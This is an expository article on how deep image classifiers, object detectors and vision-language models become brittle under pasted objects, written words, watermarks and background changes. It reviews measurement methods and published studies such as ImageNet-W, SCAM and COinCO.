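# Brittleness of deep image classifiers to added objects, context and natural image changes

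## What it means for a classifier to be brittle, and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a list, such as "golf ball" or "pier". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numerical settings learned from labelled examples. The best of them label about nine in ten images correctly on the standard test. But these networks can change their output when someone pastes an unrelated object into the picture, swaps the background, or retakes the photograph in fog or from a step to the left, even though a person would still name the object correctly. Researchers call a classifier brittle if changes like these often alter its output and robust if they seldom do, though how brittle it appears depends a good deal on the method of counting.

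### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The image is typically 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. In a convolutional network, the dominant design of the 2010s, the first layer slides small filters across the grid and records how well each spot matches each filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of earlier ones, so their filters match larger and more complicated patterns. Many layers also subsample, meaning they keep only some of the positions, such as every second one. These reductions multiply across layers, and Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, put the combined factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a network of that period.

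At the end, the network pools the responses, usually by averaging them over the whole image, and converts the result into one score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually treat as probabilities. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Vision transformers, the main alternative design, cut the image into square patches and mix information among all of them, but they also produce a score for each label.

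This procedure does not isolate the object before computing the scores, so grass, sky and a watermark in the corner can all affect them. Training adjusts the filters until the correct label tends to get the highest score on the training images, and it can make use of any pattern that helps, wherever it is in the image.

Most of those images come from ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the dataset's makers collected pictures from the web for categories in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and then paid online workers to confirm that the named object was present. The workers saw no alternative labels. ImageNet-1k, the version now in general use, dates from 2012 and was used in the yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).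 The dataset has 1,000 classes, more than a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers report accuracy on the validation images.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show no object from any class. This matters for brittleness because a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it has several correct labels. If a small edit changes the prediction from "keyboard" to "desk", the prediction is unstable even though both labels are correct.

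### Detectors and vision-language models

An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and labels each box. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, represent each detection by its box coordinates, a score and a category. Unlike a classifier, a detector can therefore miss an object, misplace its box, or stop detecting an object far from the edit. Before counting changes, an experimenter has to match the boxes in the edited image to those in the original.

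A vision-language model is trained on images and text together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP, the best-known early example, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. To classify an image with CLIP, one converts the image and each candidate label into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose list is closest to the image's. This requires no training on ImageNet's labels.

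Newer models of this type write text, so someone must turn the text into a label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of doing so: let the model describe the image freely and find the nearest class name, offer it four choices, or put all 1,000 names in the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 62.0% with free description but only 43.4% with the full list when any off-list reply counted as wrong. Some of these models' apparent recognition errors therefore come from the way they are tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still trailed EVA-02, a model trained specifically for ImageNet's classes, by 77.6% to 91.4% on the corrected labels of Volkov and colleagues.

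### Changes that leave the label alone

A label-preserving change is an edit or natural change after which people would still give the target object the same label. This has little to do with how many pixels change. Two short pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, while a large sticker on the wall behind a dog alters thousands of pixels without changing the dog's label.

The changes studied fall into four families. Overlays put something on top of the image or scene, such as a pasted object, a written label or a watermark. Background changes keep the object and replace its surroundings. Changes of light, weather or sensor affect the whole picture, such as dusk, snow, blur, electronic noise or heavy compression. The fourth family is small camera movements. When a camera turns slightly, a thin strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side, a new strip enters on the other, and everything else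 shifts by a few pixels. The families overlap, since a pasted object also hides some background. Any of these changes can be so severe that the original label no longer applies, as when fog hides the object, so experimenters grade their severity.

These tests require no knowledge of the model, unlike adversarial perturbations. To make an adversarial perturbation, an attacker computes which tiny adjustment of the pixel values does most to push a particular network towards a wrong label, then adds it to the image. The result usually looks identical to the original and may not work on a different network. Azulay and Weiss instead fixed a one-pixel change in advance and applied it to 1,000 ImageNet images. In the worst combination of network and procedure, the predicted label changed nearly 30% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise moved a pasted object across a picture in regular steps,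 without any optimisation. Failures under changes like these can occur in ordinary use, without an attacker.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

The accuracy drop is the share of images the model classifies correctly before the change minus the share it classifies correctly after it. A flip is any change in the predicted label between two versions of the same image, whether or not the first prediction was right. The flip rate is the share of image pairs that have a flip.

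Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images before an edit and on 80 after it:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

The accuracy drop is zero. Yet at least 20 predictions flipped, and the number could be as high as 30, because the ten images in the bottom right corner may have gone from one wrong label to another. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, write the relation as

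$$\Delta = \text{Flip}^{+} - \text{Flip}^{-}$$

where Δ is the accuracy drop, Flip⁺ the share of images that go from right to wrong, and Flip⁻ the share that go from wrong to right. (They reserve the phrase "flip rate" for Flip⁺ alone, so their figures run lower than a count of all flips would.)

In real data, the answers that an image change makes wrong can be nearly balanced by those it makes right. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, multiple-choice questions about pictures before and after shifting the pictures slightly. Of 27,944 trials, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, while about 6% of answers changed. Cancellation is strongest for mild changes, so a study of such changes that reports only accuracy will miss much of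 the instability. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues on MMBench, a set of questions about images, low-severity changes produced 1.8% harmful flips and 1.1% helpful ones, averaged over nine models. At high severity the figures were 6.3% and 1.8%.

The flip rate does not measure accuracy, so a program that labels every image "dog" has a flip rate of zero despite being useless. A flip also does not show how far the scores moved, since a trivial change can swap two labels that were almost tied. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured the change in the probability of the top label. The flip rate needs no correct labels, because it compares the model's output on the changed image with its output on the original. This is an advantage on a dataset with as many label errors as ImageNet.

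### Average case and worst case

Both measures still leave open which changes to count. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C test set of degraded images, set out two answers. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image with right label $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that ordinary test images come from. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions $c$, weighted roughly by how common each is in the world. Average-case robustness is then

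$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

In words: choose a corruption, apply it to the images, note the share that the classifier still gets right, and average over corruptions. Worst-case robustness replaces the average with a search:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of pixel changes added to the image, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size and $b$ is a small limit on that size. The formula uses the pattern that leaves the classifier with the fewest correct labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure stability by replacing $y$ with $f(x)$ in the average. One minus the result is the average flip rate.

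Taken literally, the worst-case formula uses a single $\delta$ for every image. A search can instead pick the most damaging change for each image separately, which can only make the result worse or leave it the same. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) did this for small camera movements and also reported the average over the same movements. For DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, the predicted label stayed the same under 95.9% of random shifts at a shift size of nine pixels. Only 84.2% of images kept their label under the most damaging shift, so the model's failure rate is about 4% or 16%, depending on the measure.

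A worst-case figure also grows with the number of changes tried. Wani and colleagues tested shifts, rotations, crops and text overlays, and found that the answer flipped in 7.9% of all trials, but flipped at least once for 37.6% of images. Saxena and colleagues use "worst case" differently, to mean the most damaging of 133 kinds and strengths of change, each averaged over all images. By this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B loses 30.2 points from a starting accuracy of 90.2%, although its mean loss across all 133 is about 2.5 points.

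### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Test images of a kind absent or very rare in training are called out-of-distribution. Even ImageNet contains a shift. In their 2024 review of the dataset, Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while the validation images show only kayaks.

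A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around. It had relied on position, which predicted the training labels as well as shape did, so the network could not have learned from those images that shape was the intended rule.

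The two ideas fit together in a piece of notation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits an image into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. For a cow, these might be the animal's shape and the grass. The dangerous shift is one in which the core features keep their relation to the label while the spurious ones do not:

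$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c\mid y)=P_{\text{test}}(x^c\mid y),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s\mid y)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s\mid y)$$

A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows fails when a cow is on a beach, even though the cow looks the same. Such shortcuts do not explain every kind of brittleness. Classifiers can also fail when an image shifts by one pixel, which does not change the cow's position relative to the grass. Azulay and Weiss attribute this failure partly to subsampling.

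### What each kind of study can show

Edited images are the best way to isolate a cause. The two versions differ only in the edit, so if the prediction flips, the edit caused the change. But an edit can introduce more than the intended change. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges, which may themselves be out-of-distribution. Azulay and Weiss had a similar problem with their one-pixel shifts. A ResNet-50 network changed its top label 6% of the time when they moved a crop window across the photograph, and 20% of the time when they shrank the photograph, set it in a black frame and moved it by one pixel within the frame. The unfamiliar frame seems to have made the network much more sensitive to the shift.

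Real photographs avoid such artefacts, but a cow on a beach differs from a cow in a pasture in light, distance and pose as well as background. Unless the photographer controls these, it is unclear which one caused a failure. The labels may also be wrong. Volkov and colleagues checked images on which two strong models agreed in six test sets that reuse ImageNet's classes, and estimated label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's. Label errors may therefore account for part of an accuracy drop on such a set.

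Field reports show the consequences of brittleness. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Such a case shows more clearly than a benchmark score how a shortcut could harm a patient. But field reports seldom yield a failure rate, because people write up the striking errors and don't count the images that caused no trouble.

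## Experiments that add an object, a label or a watermark

One direct way to test whether a network depends on context is to paste an out-of-place object into a picture. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) pasted a guitar over part of a monkey in a photograph of a jungle, and a deep network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. The network also labelled the monkey a person when they pasted in a motorbike or a bicycle, and it labelled the bicycle's handlebar a bird. The network was acting as an object detector, since it gave separate labels to separate things in one picture.

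Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's training images included no monkeys with guitars and no guitars in jungles, but did include people with musical instruments and birds in jungles. The guitar therefore counted as evidence for a person, and the jungle as evidence for a bird. They describe this as over-fitting to the typical context of an object.

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, attribute the problem to the limited size of datasets. In early collections of captioned photographs, for example, giraffes appeared only with trees. Captioning programs trained on these collections failed to mention giraffes in pictures without trees, even when a giraffe was the most prominent object. Yuille and Liu doubt that larger datasets will be enough, because the number of possible scenes grows too fast. A graphics program with 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture, can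 draw 10³⁹ different pictures of a single object if each setting has 1,000 possible values.

Three monkey pictures are too few to show how often a pasted object changes a label. They also don't isolate context as the cause, because the guitar hides part of the monkey. A plain grey patch of the same shape would help to separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues' larger experiment tested only the effect of hiding. They pasted other objects over photographs of vehicles, covering between 20% and 80% of the vehicle, and tested how well networks found parts such as wheels and headlights. When the pasted objects hid much of the vehicle, deep networks did worse than a simpler model that combined votes from several local patterns.

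### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues systematically measured how adding an object to a photograph affects object detectors. They used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. In their opening example, they cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. The detector, the most accurate of the five they used, missed the elephant at several positions and labelled it a chair at another. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books when the elephant was at certain positions, and its label for a chair changed to couch.

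To avoid relying on one contrived scene, they then chose random pairs of photographs, cut a random object from one and moved it across the other in regular steps. They discarded objects too large to move around or too small to recognise out of context. In one picture, a keyboard pasted near two hot dogs led the same detector to label a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard elsewhere, it labelled one hot dog as a teddy bear. These examples are some of the worst results, as ranked by the number of new categories that appeared.

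For an average, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and moved the pasted object in steps of five pixels. At each position they compared the detector's boxes with its boxes on the original photograph. They paired boxes that had the same label so as to make the total overlap as large as possible, with an overlap of 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The score for a position is

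$$S=\frac{\text{sum of overlaps of the paired boxes}}{\max(n_{\text{edited}}-1,\; n_{\text{original}})}$$

where $n_{\text{edited}}$ and $n_{\text{original}}$ are the numbers of boxes in the two pictures. The formula subtracts one so that correctly detecting the pasted object costs nothing.

Suppose the original picture has four boxes. After the edit, the detector finds three of those objects again, each with an overlap of 0.9, misses the fourth, and detects the pasted object. The edited picture then has four boxes, and the score is 2.7 / max(3, 4) = 0.675. Rosenfeld and colleagues count a position as disturbed if its score is below a chosen threshold. This position would count as disturbed at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5, even though the detector missed one of the four original objects.

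They report the share of disturbed positions at several thresholds:

| Positions included | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% |

The 20.6% includes many positions where the pasted object hides another object, which a detector could not be expected to find. The 4.5% is the best measure of an effect at a distance, because the pasted object cannot have hidden any of the objects that the detector lost or relabelled at those positions. The figures at 0.95 are harder to interpret, because a box can fail that test by moving slightly. All of these numbers come from only 29 images, and Rosenfeld and colleagues do not name the detector they used.

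Most of the disturbances involved more than a changed label. When Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed boxes with different labels to match, the share of disturbed positions at the 0.5 threshold fell only from 20.6% to 15.9%. In the remaining cases, boxes had disappeared, appeared or moved.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new positions within the same photograph, to address the objection that a detector cannot be expected to cope with pairs of objects it has never seen together. This still caused errors. A cow's foot was labelled a "remote" when it was near a television, and part of a plant was labelled a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. As in the monkey example, the wrong label suits the neighbouring object. However, these errors come from four randomly picked pictures, and no error rate is given.

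### Why a pasted object might affect its neighbours

Rosenfeld and colleagues list several possible causes. The simplest is that the pasted object hides part of a different object. A second is the cut-out's unfamiliar sharp outline. A third is that the scene is unlikely, such as an elephant among books. Detectors seem to use which objects appear together as evidence, even though nobody designed them to. Subsampling, described in the previous section, can explain why the pasted object's label changes when the object moves by a few pixels.

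A further cause is non-maximum suppression, a final step in detection. A detector usually proposes many boxes for the same object, and this step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. If a pasted object hides part of a chair and the chair's box disappears, a box that it had been suppressing may survive. That box can then suppress another, so a local change can spread across the picture.

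Rosenfeld and colleagues favour feature interference as the explanation, meaning that responses to different objects get mixed before the detector assigns a label. Many detectors pool the network's responses inside a rectangle around each candidate object. A rectangle around a cat also contains some of the floor and perhaps part of a nearby object. Each response also depends on a wide area of the image, so pixels outside the rectangle can affect the label too.

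They tested this on a picture in which YOLOv3, a fast detector, had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. They first blacked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label remained "zebra". They then also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box, and the label became "cat". Finally, they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". The cat's pixels were the same throughout, so the last change must have come from outside the box.

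The test used only one picture, and both the black fill and the noise are unlike ordinary training images. It therefore shows that outside pixels can affect a label, but not that they usually cause the errors in natural scenes. The 4.5% figure gives some further support, because at those positions the pasted object covered none of the detected objects. This rules out hiding as the cause, along with any chain of suppression that starts with a hidden object. Cut-out edges remain a possible cause.

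Non-maximum suppression and pooling within a box apply only to detectors, but the other causes can also affect image classifiers. Mixing is, if anything, more direct in a classifier, because the classifier usually averages responses over the whole image, including the pasted object.

### From cutting and pasting to inpainting

Newer studies avoid the sharp outlines with inpainting, in which a generative model fills a marked region with content that blends into its surroundings. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2026), Yang, Jordan and colleagues applied inpainting to COCO photographs. For each photograph, they picked one object at random, marked a slightly enlarged box around it, and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace the object with one from a random COCO category. The resulting dataset, COinCO, contains 97,722 edited images, including one of a horse next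 to urinals and one of a refrigerator in a giraffe enclosure.

Three large vision-language models then classified whether each new object fit its scene, based on its location, its size and the other objects present. All three agreed on 73,929 images, and they classified the new object as out of context in 64,879 of them. On a sample of 1,000, people agreed with the models' classification 95.1% of the time.

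The method has its own biases. Yang and colleagues found that stronger image generators were worse at producing objects that did not belong in a scene, so they kept the older Stable Diffusion. They also used a detector, YOLOv8x, to check that each new object had appeared, and discarded the image after three failed attempts. In a set of 1,000 images, YOLOv8x found only 67.9% of the objects that human annotators accepted. Some of those misses may be the kind of failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues described, but there is no matched set of ordinary scenes for comparison. Because COinCO leaves out objects that the detector kept missing, it would understate how often unusual surroundings make a detector fail.

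In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used COinCO to test how much information an object's surroundings carry about it, though they did not use the dataset to measure flips. They trained a model to predict which of 80 categories of object had originally occupied the edited region. It was right 16.3% of the time, against 1.25% for random guessing. When it only had to name the broader group, such as animals or furniture, it was right 35.1% of the time, against 8.3%. A method that used only the identities of the other objects in the scene did little better than chance, at 1.5% and 9.4%, so the useful information must include more than a list of neighbours. The position, size and shape of the region probably contributed too, because the model received them as input. A network trained to name objects can improve its accuracy by using such information, but it will then be misled when an object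 turns up in an unusual place.

They also trained small vision-language models to judge whether an object fits its scene. On unaltered COCO photographs, accuracy on questions about location rose from 47.6% to 91.4%. Every object in those photographs counted as fitting, so part of the gain could come from the models answering "yes" more often. On a balanced set of edited images, the gain was smaller, from 67.6% to 75.4%.

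Researchers can also avoid editing artefacts by looking for odd combinations in unedited photographs. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, searched COCO for objects that appear in unexpected scenes, and for objects that a scene suggests but does not contain. They tested 18 vision-language models and two detectors that accept any category name on both kinds of case, and performance fell significantly overall. But a language model helped to select objects that were hard to recognise, so the fall is not an average over ordinary photographs.

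### Notes and written labels

A written word differs from other added objects because it can be the name of a wrong class. Misclassification caused by written words became widely known through CLIP, a model built by OpenAI. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was "learning to read". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that CLIP labelled an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was added. OpenAI believed that no earlier system had shown this weakness.

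CLIP's training helps explain the error, because the model learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the web. If a picture contains the word "iPod", the accompanying text often does too, so visible lettering is a useful clue. When the word is on a note attached to an apple, the same clue leads CLIP to the wrong label.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SCAM* with 1,162 real photographs. Nine people used nine different smartphones to photograph everyday objects in homes, shops and streets. They put a sticky note next to each object with an unrelated English word handwritten on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made two edited versions of every photograph. In one they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, and in the other they put the word back in a computer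 font. All three versions therefore contain the note and differ only in the writing.

Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the handwriting reduced accuracy by an average of about 26 percentage points. Several of OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse than average, including ViT-L-14-336, which fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing would give 50%. With the handwriting present, this model chose the written word about twice as often as the object's name.

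The average depends on the two-way choice, because a model whose thousand labels did not include the written word could not make the same mistake. But the two-way choice reasonably represents an application in which both words are plausible answers. Accuracy was generally high when the writing was painted over, which shows that the writing caused most of the errors.

Computer lettering had a stronger effect than handwriting on these models, with an average drop of 36 points. Westerhoff and colleagues still consider it a good substitute for real notes because the two versions mostly fool a model on the same photographs. Among models that scored above 90% without the writing, on average neither version fooled the model on 648 photographs, both did on 341, only the computer lettering did on 154, and only the handwriting did on 18. Computer lettering is therefore good for finding vulnerable images,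 but it exaggerates the error rate for models of this type.

Among the 99 models, size made no noticeable difference, but training data mattered a great deal. Ten versions of one model, with the same design but different training data, scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the photographs with handwriting. Filtering training data with an existing model may spread the weakness. A version trained on a large web collection scored 88.7%, but the score was 71.2% when the collection's makers had used an OpenAI CLIP model to keep only image-text pairs that matched well. Pictures that contain their own captions probably pass such a filter easily, so filtering would leave a larger share of them in the training set.

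Westerhoff and colleagues also tested text-writing vision-language models, which combine an image-processing network with a large language model. The LLaVA models are the most informative because all of them process images with the vulnerable ViT-L-14-336. The versions with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings a network learns) lost 39.1 and 40.9 points, while the 34-billion version lost only 14.1. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters lost 39.2, 47.1 and 15.8 points. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2.

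A larger language model therefore seems to make a system less susceptible to the writing, even when its image-processing network remains vulnerable. The pattern is inconsistent, though, as Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, lost 27.9 points, about twice as many as the largest LLaVA model. These systems also differ in training. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the image-processing network of a LLaVA model with a less vulnerable one and found no clear gain in robustness.

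Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested how such an error could affect a household robot. In a simulated home, they put up stickers bearing the name of the object the robot was supposed to fetch. When CLIP gave that name to the wrong object, the robot stored the label in its map of the home and kept it after the sticker was out of view. The robot could then pick up and deliver the wrong object. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes. Iranmanesh and Liu had selected these from 1,199 because they could clearly attribute any failure in them to the stickers. They had also added CLIP to the robot's software themselves, since its original detector was not vulnerable to this kind of error. The study therefore demonstrates a possible consequence but provides little evidence of how often it would occur in existing robots.

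### The carton watermark

Writing in an image can also mislead a network that was never trained on text. Many of ImageNet's training images for "carton" have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that these watermarks name carton factories or people to contact there. None of the class's validation images has one. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labels only 48% of those images correctly, compared with 76% over all classes, apparently because it learned to rely partly on the watermark.

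Li and colleagues created a test set called ImageNet-W by putting a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, in the centre of every ImageNet validation image. With the watermark, an image of a goldfish was misclassified as a carton, and ResNet-50's overall accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%. However, the watermark raised accuracy on images of real cartons by 40 percentage points.

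The average loss across the models they tested was 10.7 points. That figure depends heavily on the choice of models, since about a third of those listed are versions of ResNet-50. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Main training images | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark | Change for cartons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
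| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 points | +34 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 points | +34 points |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 points | +30 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million web images | 76.5% | −4.4 points | +12 points |

ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, starts with almost the same accuracy as ResNet-50 but loses only a third as much when the watermark is added. A model's design therefore affects this weakness, and accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to it. The last two columns also measure different things. MAE ViT-H/14 loses only 3.5 points overall, yet the watermark still raises its accuracy on cartons by 30 points. The model still associates the characters with cartons, but the association seldom outweighs the evidence from a clearly visible object such as a goldfish.

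Adding the watermark raises CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 points, even though CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a web collection of up to two billion images that others have used to train versions of CLIP. Collecting more web images does not remove a shortcut that is common on the web.

Wrong predictions of "carton" explain only part of the drop in accuracy. When Li and colleagues added the watermark, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but the probability it gave to "carton" rose by an average of only 7.6 points. The characters must also have shifted predictions towards other labels, or obscured the objects enough to cause errors.

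Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for other labels linked to the characters. They added random strings of seven characters at random positions in 998 ImageNet images, using Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits, and examined the score for each of the 1,000 classes in 20 networks. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the string gets a higher score for a given class than a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 0.5 means the string makes no difference, and 1 means every image with the string scores higher than every image without it.

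Chinese characters produced much higher values than the other three kinds of string. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has an obvious connection with writing. For the other scripts, the most affected classes naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Some class scores also fell consistently when Chinese characters were present. In GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the characters.

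The contrast between scripts is good evidence that the cause lies in ImageNet's particular watermarks, because all four kinds of string cover the image in a similar way. But these values measure shifts in scores, not changes in the predicted label. The score for "broom" can rise in every image without overtaking the score for the correct label. Bykov and colleagues therefore show that the association is widespread, but the evidence for how much a watermark can reduce accuracy comes from ImageNet-W. A network can also rely on a watermark and a background at once, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen the other.

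### Irrelevant additions and newer vision-language models

Recent studies of added objects mostly ask models to answer questions about images. This tests more than classification, because a model can recognise everything in the picture and still use the wrong part of it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, a test designed to add true but irrelevant information to each picture without changing the correct answer. It started with 800 questions about images, mostly from mathematical and scientific tests. Human annotators made 100 examples, which GPT-5.5 then followed to write editing instructions for the remaining pictures. An image generator carried out the instructions, and 506 edited images remained after people had checked every result.

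Sun and colleagues were particularly interested in reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They compared several of these with the ordinary models from which they derive. The results include:

| Model | Accuracy before edit | Accuracy after edit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
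| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

The newer model in each family lost fewer points than the older one. All five reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL lost more than the original, with drops of 8.1 to 12.8 points. Blur, noise and similar corruptions of the same 506 pictures affected the ordinary and reasoning versions about equally, so poorer perception of the images does not explain the larger drops. The smaller differences in the table deserve some caution, since the gap between the two Qwen3 models is about 14 answers out of 506.

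Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models mentioned the added material. GPT-5 mentioned it in 9.1% of its correct answers and 53.4% of its wrong ones. This suggests that the additions often entered the reasoning that led to an error, but the 53.4% figure overstates how many errors they caused. About 11% of all GPT-5's answers were wrong and mentioned the addition, while its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. Unless the additions also corrected many answers, GPT-5 would have got most of those questions wrong without them.

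The additions were not optimised against any of the tested models, but the annotators could choose material that suggested a plausible wrong answer. The drops are therefore probably larger than an arbitrary irrelevant object would cause.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, varied the number and meaning of irrelevant items in pictures. In language models, irrelevant text can lead to longer and less effective reasoning. Visual distractors also lowered accuracy, but they did not lengthen the reasoning. Unusually long reasoning is therefore not a sign that a picture has distracted the model.

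Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, gave three open models a question about one image together with several irrelevant images. Accuracy fell even when a model correctly identified the image that the question was about. They blocked selected connections inside Qwen2.5-VL and traced part of the interference to its middle layers, where information from the irrelevant images reached the parts of the network that process the question's text. The distractors were separate images rather than an object added to the scene, such as an elephant pasted into a living room. But the result is similar to the feature interference that Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed for detectors, because information from other objects or images can affect the answer even when the model selects the right one.

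## Experiments that change the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) kept the object in each image and replaced everything around it. The researchers needed images with a bounding box, a rectangle that an annotator has drawn around the object. ImageNet's original classes had too few such images, so they grouped 370 of the 1,000 classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

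To make background-only images, they painted the box around the object black or covered it with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the image. To move an object to a new background, they needed its outline, so they ran GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates which pixels belong to the object. They then pasted the object onto a background-only image. They manually removed any test image in which the outline missed the object or included much of the old background.

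The experiment used three kinds of composite image. An insect could get the background of another insect picture, of a picture from a random class, or of a picture from one particular other class, which was the same for all insects. The last kind, called "next-class" backgrounds, are the most misleading on average because they consistently suggest the same wrong label.

### The background gap

Comparing ordinary photographs with random-class composites would mix the effect of the new background with the effect of the editing. Composites have rough edges and traces of the old background, which can cause errors whatever the new background shows. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the ordinary photographs and 76.3% on the random-class composites, a fall of about 20 points. It scored 82.3% on the same-class composites, so about 14 of those 20 points were lost even when the new background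 suited the object.

Xiao and colleagues therefore compared the two sets of composites with each other:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same-class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random-class}}$$

Both sets went through the same cutting and pasting, so the losses from that processing roughly cancel. The remaining gap, 6 points for this network, is the effect of changing the class that the background suggests. It probably understates how much a network depends on an object's usual surroundings, because the classes are so broad that a duck in a woodpecker's forest counts as having a same-class background.

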